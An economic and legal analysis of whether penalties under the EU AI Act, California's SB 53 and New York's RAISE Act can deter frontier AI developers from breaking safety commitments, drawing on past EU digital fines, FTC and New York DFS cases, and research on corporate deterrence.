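Suppose a developer with a turnover of $10 billion has promised in its framework to have outsiders test each new model before release. The tests would take another week. A competitor is about to launch a better model, and the developer expects its own to sell well only until then, so it skips the tests and releases the model a week sooner. The extra week brings in $60 million of sales, and running the model costs half of that, so the gain G is $30 million. OpenAI takes in about $960 million a week at an annual run rate of $50 billion, so the extra sales equal about 6 percent of OpenAI's weekly revenue.

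In the EU, the Commission could argue that skipping the tests breached the duty to evaluate a model with systemic risk, though it could not fine the company for breaking its framework as such. The cap is 3 percent of $10 billion, or $300 million. A fine of that size would deter the company if the probability of punishment were above 30 ÷ 300, or 10 percent. Maximum fines are rare, though. A fine of $75 million, a quarter of the cap, would deter it only if the probability were above 40 percent, and a fine of $30 million would not deter it at any probability.

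California caps the penalty for one breach of the framework at $1 million, while the gain is $30 million. Even if it were certain to be punished, the company would still be $29 million better off. If it also published a false statement about the tests and a deficient transparency report, the state could argue for three violations and $3 million. New York's maximum for the same three violations would be $7 million, if a court treated the later ones as repeats.

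To deter this release, the states would need many more violations:

| Probability of punishment | Californian violations needed | New York violations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 31 | 11 |
| 50% | 61 | 21 |
| 10% | 301 | 101 |

The figures assume the maximum penalty for every violation, and the New York column assumes that every violation after the first is subject to the $3 million cap. If New York's courts applied that cap only after an earlier judgment, its figures would match California's. A single release is unlikely to produce 31 violations unless a court counts each day or each broken promise separately.

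By the same arithmetic, if a single Californian penalty has a 10 percent chance of being imposed, the expected penalty is at most $100,000, so it outweighs only gains smaller than that. OpenAI takes in about $95,000 of revenue a minute at its November run rate.

More investigators or compulsory audits would raise p. Becker mentions a common view among people with judicial experience that a higher probability of punishment prevents more offenses than a harsher punishment. For a company that cares only about profit, a 10 percent increase in either the probability or the punishment has the same effect. But no increase in p can make up for a cap that is smaller than the gain, so better detection would strengthen the EU's threat in this example much more than California's.

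A lawmaker could also base the penalty on the harm instead of the gain. Friedman (1981) distinguishes these two criteria and, for harm, quotes the legal scholar Richard Posner's rule that the best penalty is the social cost of the offense divided by the probability that the offender will pay. Suppose that skipping the tests added a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident costing $1 billion. The expected harm would be $1 million, so with a 10 percent probability of punishment the best penalty would be $10 million, ten times California's cap. If the added chance of the accident were one in a hundred, the best penalty would be $100 million.

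The harm criterion gives no reason to tie penalties to turnover, because an accident does the same damage whether its developer earns $600 million a year or $60 billion. The gain criterion does give a reason, since a week's head start is usually worth more to a company with more customers. California's fixed cap would therefore make sense under the harm criterion if it were much higher. At $1 million, it is high enough only for breaches that add very little danger or that the state is almost certain to punish.

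### Eighty violations at the maximum

California's lawsuit against OpenAI cites more than 80 incidents. If a court found 80 violations of SB 53 and ordered the maximum penalty for each, the total would be $80 million. However, California has not charged OpenAI with any violation of SB 53, and many of the incidents probably fall outside the act's narrow definition of a reportable incident.

OpenAI would take in $80 million in about 14 hours at its November run rate. That sum is 200 times the $400,000 that the state could obtain under the Unfair Competition Law by counting each incident once against each defendant, but about a fifth of the maximum EU fine based on OpenAI's 2025 turnover. Under New York's higher cap for repeat violations, the same 80 violations would come to $238 million. Even a very successful case under either state law would therefore cost OpenAI less than the largest single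 fine the Commission could impose.

In the early-release example, an $80 million penalty would deter the company if the probability of punishment were above 37.5 percent. That total depends on courts counting many violations, so the unsettled question of how they count them matters more to SB 53's deterrent effect than the $1 million maximum per violation does.

### When the rule misjudges a company

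The calculation can underestimate deterrence because many of the duties cost little to meet. A developer that has already tested a model saves very little by not publishing a summary of the results. If publishing would cost $50,000 in staff time, a $1 million penalty deters the company whenever the chance of being penalized is above 5 percent. That chance is plausible for a missing document, since anyone can notice it. The state caps are therefore better suited to the disclosure duties that make up most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act than to promises that could delay a release. However, a company with embarrassing results, whose report the public most needs, would gain much more by not publishing.

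Managers also make decisions for reasons that do not appear in the company's accounts. All three penalties fall on the company, so an executive who receives a bonus for an early launch might leave before any penalty is imposed. Another might give up a profitable shortcut for fear of dismissal or of questioning under oath, even if the penalty were trivial. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, treat the choice between fines and imprisonment as one of the basic questions in enforcement. None of the three clauses provides for imprisonment, so managers' personal incentives depend mostly on their employers.

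If the formula also includes R, the profit a company loses because customers or investors hear of the breach, the condition becomes p × (F + R) > G. In the example, with a single Californian violation and a 10 percent probability, R would have to be above $299 million. At the same profit margin, that means about $600 million of lost sales, or 1.2 percent of a year's revenue for a company with a run rate of $50 billion. A modest loss of customers would therefore deter a breach far more than the penalty. The public can also learn of a breach without a court case, so the probability of losing customers may be higher than the probability of paying the penalty.

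There is little recent sign that customers punish safety failures this way. The attack on Hugging Face became public in July, and OpenAI's revenue still rose by nearly 50 percent between the second and third quarters. It might have grown faster without the attack, so this is only weak evidence. Its run rate then stalled between September and the end of November, which The Standard attributes largely to the weak debut of a new model, GPT-6.2. NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check* estimates that OpenAI would fall about $12 billion short of its year-end target for annualized revenue. When customers react this strongly to model quality, a good release is worth more, so a developer gains more by skipping a safety step that would hold up the release.

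A fine can also be small beside the losses and spending of a developer that depends on investors. OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), or about $118 million a day. Its maximum EU fine on 2025 turnover would equal a little over three days of those losses. It would also equal about a week of OpenAI's 2025 research and development spending, which Jacobs's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* puts at $19.18 billion.

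OpenAI says it has more than $130 billion on its balance sheet, so it is not about to run out of money. But NDTV Profit reports that its latest funding round will be smaller than planned and that it has lowered its target valuation to $1.25 trillion. One percent of that valuation is $12.5 billion, about 32 times the EU cap. If executives believed that releasing a model late would lower the valuation by even 1%, no fine under the three laws would change their decision. Deterrence depends on what they believe, even if they are wrong about the effect. A fine due several years later would matter even less to a company that really was close to failure, because the company might not exist by then.

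Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that Anthropic made a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that was a non-cash accounting charge. Its operating loss was $693 million, and it held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. It could pay its current maximum EU fine with about 0.1 percent of that money. Its plan to list its shares at a valuation of $1.4 trillion creates a larger financial risk. If news of a serious breach lowered that valuation by 0.1 percent, shareholders would lose $1.4 billion, about ten times the maximum fine on its 2025 turnover.

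## What earlier fines on large companies show about deterrence

No frontier AI developer has yet paid a penalty under any of the three laws, so the best guide to how regulators will enforce them is their record with similar laws. The closest are three EU laws that base their maximum fines on turnover: the GDPR, the Digital Services Act (DSA) and the Digital Markets Act (DMA). The DMA regulates "gatekeepers", companies whose platforms many businesses need to reach their customers. The Commission enforces the DMA and, for the largest platforms, the DSA, while national authorities enforce the GDPR. In the United States, the nearest comparisons are the Federal Trade Commission's $5 billion order against Facebook and the cybersecurity cases of New York's DFS.

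### How far the fines fall below the caps

The table lists some of the best-known fines. The shares are estimates based on the parent group's revenue in its last full year before the fine.

| Company and law | Case began | Fine imposed | Fine | Share of turnover | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, GDPR | May 2018 | January 2019 | €50 million | 0.05% | 4% |
| Meta, GDPR | August 2020 | May 2023 | €1.2 billion | 1.1% | 4% |
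| Apple, DMA | March 2024 | April 2025 | €500 million | 0.15% | 10% |
| Meta, DMA | March 2024 | April 2025 | €200 million | 0.14% | 10% |
| X, DSA | December 2023 | December 2025 | €120 million | unknown | 6% |
| Temu, DSA | October 2024 | May 2026 | €200 million | about 0.4% | 6% |
| AliExpress, DSA | March 2024 | July 2026 | €550 million | about 0.45% | 6% |
| Google, DMA (two fines) | March 2024 | July 2026 | €890 million | 0.25% | 10% |

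Most of these fines are below half a percent of turnover. Among the companies that publish accounts, the exception is Meta's GDPR fine for sending Europeans' data to the United States, which was about 27 percent of the maximum. Ireland's regulator had not planned to fine Meta, but the other European regulators overruled it and told it to start its calculation between 20 and 100 percent of the maximum. Under the AI Act, only the Court of Justice can increase a fine the Commission sets, and only if the provider appeals.

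X is private, so its turnover is uncertain. If it earned about $3 billion a year, as press estimates suggest, its fine was between 4 and 5 percent of its revenue and not far below the cap. The same sum would have been trivial for Google. The Commission seems to base the amount of a fine more on the breach than on the company's turnover, which sets the upper limit. The European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) explains the Temu fine by the nature of the infringement, the number of EU users affected and the duration.

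According to Enikos' *Γιατί η Κομισιόν επέβαλε πρόστιμο-μαμούθ 550 εκατ. ευρώ στην AliExpress*, a Greek report on the decision, the Commission treated the novelty of the DSA as a mitigating factor when it fined AliExpress. AI developers could expect a similar reduction, because the AI Act's rules on models are newer still and no earlier decision explains what "mitigate systemic risks" requires.

The developer in the example that skips a week of tests gained $30 million and had a turnover of $10 billion. A fine at Apple's rate of 0.15 percent would be $15 million, which would not deter the developer even if the fine were certain. A fine at AliExpress's rate would be $45 million, which would deter it only if the chance of punishment were above two in three.

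### How often and how fast

By early December 2026, the Commission had opened more than a dozen DSA proceedings and reached 20 preliminary findings of a breach, but had fined only three companies, according to the German news site inSüdthüringen. The three fines add up to €870 million. Many cases are still open, and others ended with commitments from the companies. Days before that count, the Commission closed a case against Facebook and Instagram after Meta promised, among other things, to make illegal content easier to report. The Commission has told critics that its decisions have to survive in court and that its aim is better services, not fines for their own sake.

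The three DSA cases that ended in fines took 19 to 28 months from the opening of proceedings. Kirkwood (2026) points out in *The High Stakes Behind the EU’s €890M Google DMA Fine* that the Commission nearly met the DMA's 12-month timeline with Apple and Meta but missed it by more than a year with Google. Officials said the cases were complicated and denied that American trade threats had caused the delay.

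At that pace, a case the AI Office opened in early 2027 would lead to a fine between the second half of 2028 and mid-2029. The developer would probably have replaced the model by then.

One older case suggests that the AI Office could move much faster against a company that gives a misleading answer to one of its requests. In May 2017, five months after bringing formal charges, the Commission fined Facebook €110 million for giving it incorrect or misleading information during its review of the WhatsApp takeover. The fine was about 0.4 percent of Facebook's turnover, and the cap was 1 percent for each infringement, so it came much closer to its limit than the DMA fines did. The Commission had to show only that Facebook's staff had known in 2014 that they could match user accounts across the two services, not that competition had been harmed.

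The Temu case is the closest parallel to the AI Act's safety duties, because the Commission fined the company for poorly assessing systemic risks. Temu had relied on general information about its industry and seriously underestimated how often Europeans would come across illegal products. The Commission had an independent organization buy goods on the site, and a very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests. It could use model evaluations in the same way, comparing a developer's report on a model with what outside testers get the model to do. But the Temu case took 19 months, and chargers are much easier to test than a model's ability to help with a cyberattack.

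### What the companies did after the fines

Apple changed its rules slowly after the Commission fined it for stopping app developers from telling customers about cheaper offers outside the App Store. The Commission gave it 60 days to comply or face further, periodic fines. Apple announced new terms as the deadline expired, Fortune (2025) reported. They allowed developers to point to other offers but introduced a two-tier system of fees. In August 2026 the Commission welcomed a further revision, which Apple was to introduce that October.

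The Commission threatened Apple with daily penalties that could have exceeded €50 million, according to The Star's *EU 'welcomes' Apple steps to comply with digital rules* (2026). Ten days at that rate would have equaled the original fine. From the June 2025 deadline to the August 2026 announcement, the penalties would have come to about €21 billion, assuming that Apple was in breach throughout, which it disputed. The Commission imposed none of them, although a commentary on the DMA, Wolters Kluwer's *Progress at the Expense of Accountability*, argues that Apple had failed to comply since the April 2025 decision.

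Apple seems to have responded to the threat of daily penalties rather than to the fine, since it made its first change on the last day before those penalties could begin. The 14 months that followed suggest that the threat weakened once Apple saw that the Commission preferred to keep talking. The Commission's threat is even weaker for AI models, because Article 101 gives it no usable power to fine a provider by the day.

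*DMA Health Check* (2026), by the Coalition for App Fairness, a lobby group of app developers, takes a harsher view. It says that every month of inaction made the €500 million fine look more like "the cost of doing business". The group contrasts this with the United States, where a federal judge held Apple in contempt for similar behavior and ordered it to let developers direct users to better deals. The group's members profit from lower App Store fees, but the contrast is fair, because a judge who has already given an order can punish disobedience without starting a new investigation.

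Google has paid far more than Apple and has a longer record. In 2017 the Commission fined it €2.42 billion for favoring its own shopping service in search results, and in July 2026 the Commission found under the DMA that Google was still giving its own services better treatment. The two laws have different tests, so the second finding doesn't establish that Google ignored the first decision. But the 2017 fine evidently didn't persuade Google to stop favoring its services in general. Foo, in *Google hit with $1 billion EU fine*, puts Google's EU antitrust penalties at €10.38 billion (about $11.8 billion) over nearly two decades, which is roughly six weeks of Alphabet's profit at its third-quarter 2026 rate.

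Google started changing its search results and app store rules before the 2026 fines. The European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) credits "constructive dialogue" for some of these changes and calls them substantial progress. Google says it had to remove features Europeans like, such as instant prices for hotels and flights, which suggests the changes were a burden to it. The prospect of an order probably had more effect than the €890 million in fines.

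X has done some of what the Commission wanted while fighting the fine in court, and the US government has asked to join the case on X's side. Gulf News' *US seeks to join Musk's fight against EU fine* reports that X relabeled its paid blue checkmarks "premium" instead of "verified" and promised researchers wider access to its data. The relabeling cost X little. MLex's *X’s action plan to remedy DSA breaches accepted by EU Commission* (2026) reports that the Commission accepted X's plan for the remaining changes in July 2026, even though the board of national regulators had found it inadequate overall. X has six months to carry out the plan, so it is too early to judge the result.

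Meta's advertising shows how a company can change its conduct without giving up what it wanted. In January 2023 the Irish regulator fined it €390 million because it had no valid legal basis for personalized advertising. Meta switched to a different legal basis, and when that failed too it offered Europeans a choice between accepting personalized ads and paying a subscription. The Commission then found that this choice breached the DMA because Meta had not offered a version that used less personal data, and fined it €200 million (Munch, 2025, *European Commission fines Apple and Meta for not complying with the DMA*). Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, complained that forcing the company to change its business model amounted to a multibillion-dollar tariff. Meta had reason to exaggerate, but by its own account the order to change cost at least ten times as much as the fine.

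An AI developer that the Commission fined for weak testing could respond in the same way, by adding a new kind of test that was just as weak. The AI Office would then have to start again. This is less likely if the Commission requests a specific measure under Article 93, because it can then check whether the company carried out that measure.

### Facebook's $5 billion and New York's cybersecurity cases

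In July 2019 the FTC announced a $5 billion penalty against Facebook for breaking a 2012 order on users' privacy. The penalty was about 9 percent of Facebook's 2018 revenue, a much larger share than any of the EU fines above. The same share of OpenAI's 2025 revenue would be almost $1.2 billion, three times its maximum EU fine.

When the press reported on 12 July 2019 that the FTC had approved the settlement, Facebook's shares rose by nearly 2 percent, adding about $10 billion to its market value, twice the penalty. The rise reflects only how the news compared with what investors expected, so it does not prove that the fine was too small, as people often claim. Facebook had told investors in April to expect a penalty of $3 billion to $5 billion, and its shares had risen then as well. The reaction is better evidence that investors had feared something worse, such as limits on how Facebook could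 use data.

The settlement included a 20-year order that created an independent privacy committee on the board and required Mark Zuckerberg to certify compliance every quarter, with personal civil and criminal penalties for a false certification. Two of the five FTC commissioners voted against the settlement, objecting that it did not change the company's business model and released the company from claims the FTC had not fully investigated. In 2023 the FTC accused Meta of breaking this order too, and proposed to bar it from making money from minors' data. Meta denied the accusation.

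The FTC could obtain $5 billion from Facebook because the company had already broken an order. The agency usually had no power to fine a company for a first privacy offense. SB 53 does not let the attorney general seek larger penalties for repeat violations, and the RAISE Act does so only up to $3 million. California's case against OpenAI might make larger penalties possible if it ends in an injunction, because OpenAI could then be penalized for violating a court order.

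DFS has enforced cybersecurity rules against financial companies since 2017. Its penalties in purely cybersecurity cases have mostly been a few million dollars. Residential Mortgage Services paid $1.5 million in 2021, Carnival $5 million in 2022, OneMain Financial $4.25 million in 2023 and PayPal $2 million in 2025, which was about half an hour of PayPal's revenue.

In 2020 DFS brought the first charges under its cybersecurity rules against First American, a title insurer whose website had exposed hundreds of millions of documents. DFS said each exposed piece of personal information could be a separate violation with a penalty of up to $1,000, which made the theoretical maximum very large. The company settled for $1 million in November 2023, more than four years after the leak became public. Under the RAISE Act, too, a long list of violations might raise the attorney general's opening figure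 far more than the settlement.

Still, DFS brings these cases regularly, and a company that needs a DFS license can't easily refuse to fix the problems DFS finds. When DFS imposed an $8 million penalty on the crypto trading firm Genesis Global Trading in January 2024, the firm also gave up its license. DIGIT doesn't have this licensing power over AI developers, so DFS's record probably makes DIGIT look more effective than it will be.

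### When a fine becomes a price

Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini ran the best-known experiment on small fines in ten private day-care centers in Haifa, and described it in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000). For four weeks they counted how many parents came late to collect their children. Six of the centers then introduced a fine of 10 shekels, under $3 at the time, for parents at least ten minutes late, while the other four introduced no fine.

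Late pickups in the six centers rose over the next few weeks until they were about twice as common as before, and they stayed at that level after the centers dropped the fine in the seventeenth week. There was no similar rise in the other four centers.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations. Parents may have felt bad about keeping a teacher waiting until the fine turned the teacher's extra time into something they could buy. Or they may have been unsure how the center would react to lateness, and then inferred from the fine that 10 shekels was the worst that would happen.

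I find the second explanation easier to apply to companies, because they don't feel guilt and they have lawyers to estimate the worst case. Before 2026, a developer that broke its own safety promises in California faced an unclear risk of lawsuits, political anger and new laws. SB 53 put a figure of $1 million on one part of that risk. New York's fine of $1,000 a day for failing to register looks even more like a price.

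But there are good reasons to doubt that the result carries over to AI developers. The parents faced a tiny charge with no legal finding against them, while a court judgment that a company lied about catastrophic risk would help anyone else who wanted to sue it. Other state laws also apply, so a developer could face worse than the capped fine. And the experiment shows only that a small fine can be worse than none, which is no reason to expect the same of a large one.

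### Certainty and publicity

Research on companies generally supports frequent enforcement over rare, heavy punishment. *What Works?*, a 2016 review by Natalie Schell-Busey, Sally Simpson and colleagues, combined 58 studies of how to deter corporate offenses. Laws and punishments had weak or inconsistent effects on their own, but combining measures, such as inspections and sanctions, worked better. The studies cover very different offenses and many have weak designs, so the review's estimates of the size of these effects are unreliable.

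In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (2005), Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward compared water pollution from American pulp and paper mills before and after regulators fined one of them. One extra fine in a state reduced the rate of violations there by about two-thirds in the following year. The effect on other mills was almost as strong as on the fined mill, presumably because their managers learned that the regulator was serious. Non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect.

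The study is encouraging for the AI laws in one way, because the few frontier developers watch each other and would all study the first fine. It is also evidence against relying on dialogue alone. However, the mills already reported their discharges every month and knew the legal limits, so managers could see whether they were in breach, whereas an AI developer often can't say whether it has "mitigated" a risk. The fines in the study were also plausibly a significant cost for a single mill, while a $1 million penalty probably wouldn't deter a company that earns that much in ten minutes.

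Publicizing penalties can also deter violations. From 2009, the US workplace safety regulator issued a press release whenever a penalty passed a certain threshold, usually $40,000. *Regulation by Shaming*, a 2020 paper by the economist Matthew Johnson, compares workplaces just above the threshold with those just below it. It finds that a press release led to 73 percent fewer violations at nearby workplaces in the same industry. The regulator would have needed about 210 extra inspections to get the same result.

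The AI laws make little use of publicity. The AI Office hasn't named the companies that received its August requests, and California and New York will publish only anonymous summaries of incidents. Developers therefore can't be hurt by publicity about their own records or learn much from their competitors' records. Part of the effect in Johnson's study may have come from local workers and unions who read the press release. AI developers' engineers, who can easily find other jobs, might react similarly, though there's no study of this.

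### Does reputation punish what the law doesn't?

A low cap on penalties may not be a problem if customers and investors punish misconduct severely enough, as they do in financial fraud. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, a 2008 paper by Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin, covers 585 American companies that regulators had pursued for misstating their accounts between 1978 and 2002. It puts the average legal penalty at $23.5 million and the loss of value from damaged reputation at more than 7.5 times the total of all penalties.

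The damage to a firm's reputation depends on whom it harmed. John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo studied British financial firms in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (2017). The fall in share price after a regulator announced a penalty was, on average, nearly nine times the fine and compensation, but shares fell only when the firm had wronged its own customers or investors, not when it had harmed third parties. Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly similarly found that polluters lost about as much value as they paid in legal penalties and nothing extra for reputation.

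The frontier AI laws mostly cover harms to third parties. A person who dies in an attack that a model helped to plan probably wasn't the developer's customer, and Hugging Face wasn't hurt as a user of ChatGPT. I therefore expect the reputational penalty for a safety failure to be small unless customers decide that the same carelessness threatens their own data. Companies that let agents work inside their systems have the most reason to think so. A misleading statement in a share prospectus is another exception, because it would deceive investors.

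The evidence on GDPR fines is more mixed. *The Impact of GDPR Infringement Fines on the Market Value of Firms*, a 2023 paper by Adrian Ford and colleagues, measured how listed companies' shares moved when regulators fined them. It found that shares fell about 1 percent over the first few days, which usually cost shareholders far more than the fine.

That result is weak evidence because there have been few large fines on listed companies, other news moves share prices on the same days, and a three-day fall can reverse. Facebook's shares fell almost 7 percent on the first trading day after the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke in March 2018, but had recovered by that May. OpenAI has no public share price.

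### Could larger fines backfire?

The most serious objection to larger penalties is that they might discourage companies from looking for problems. Jennifer Arlen explained why in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994). Monitoring staff prevents some offenses but uncovers others, and each discovery can become evidence against the company. If the company is liable whether or not it monitored, a higher fine increases both the savings from prevention and the expected cost of discovery. Beyond some point, the company may save money by not looking for offenses.

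This argument applies well to frontier AI because regulators depend on developers to report what their models do. If the penalty for each incident had been ten times higher, OpenAI would have had more reason not to count its 80 losses of control.

The usual way to encourage companies to report incidents is to penalize hiding an incident much more than having one. American antitrust law does this by letting the first cartel member to confess escape prosecution. After the Justice Department made that offer automatic in 1993, applications rose from about one a year to about one a month. The effect would be weaker for an AI developer, because it has employees who might confess first but no accomplices. SB 53 and the RAISE Act already penalize failing to report an incident rather than the incident itself. Neither promises a lower penalty to a company that comes forward late, although a court could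 treat that as less severe.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has made the most developed case for much larger payments from AI developers. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) starts from the fact that a company can't pay for a catastrophe, because it would be bankrupt or there would be no court left to sue in. Weil therefore wants courts to award punitive damages when an AI causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, and to base them on the risk the developer took. If a $10 million accident came with a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing $1 trillion of damage, the developer would owe about $1 billion on top of the compensation.

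This would solve the problem of fixed caps, because the payment would grow with the danger. But a court would have to estimate a probability on which experts differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Current American law also generally reserves punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, a rule Weil would change. Arlen's objection also applies to his proposal, since a developer's own records of near misses would be the best evidence against the developer.

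Companies also warn that heavy penalties will reduce investment. The strongest evidence concerns the GDPR. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019. About a third of the apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the number of new ones then fell by half. Regulators had fined hardly any app makers in that period, so most of the effect must have come from the cost of complying and the fear of fines. Some of the lost apps may have made their money from people's data.

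Legal costs can drive a small app maker out of the market, but OpenAI's maximum EU fine equals only about a week of its research and development spending. Penalties of this size would be unlikely to change how much the largest developers invest. Orders that delay a release could change that, and compliance costs might affect investment by a company just above the $500 million threshold.
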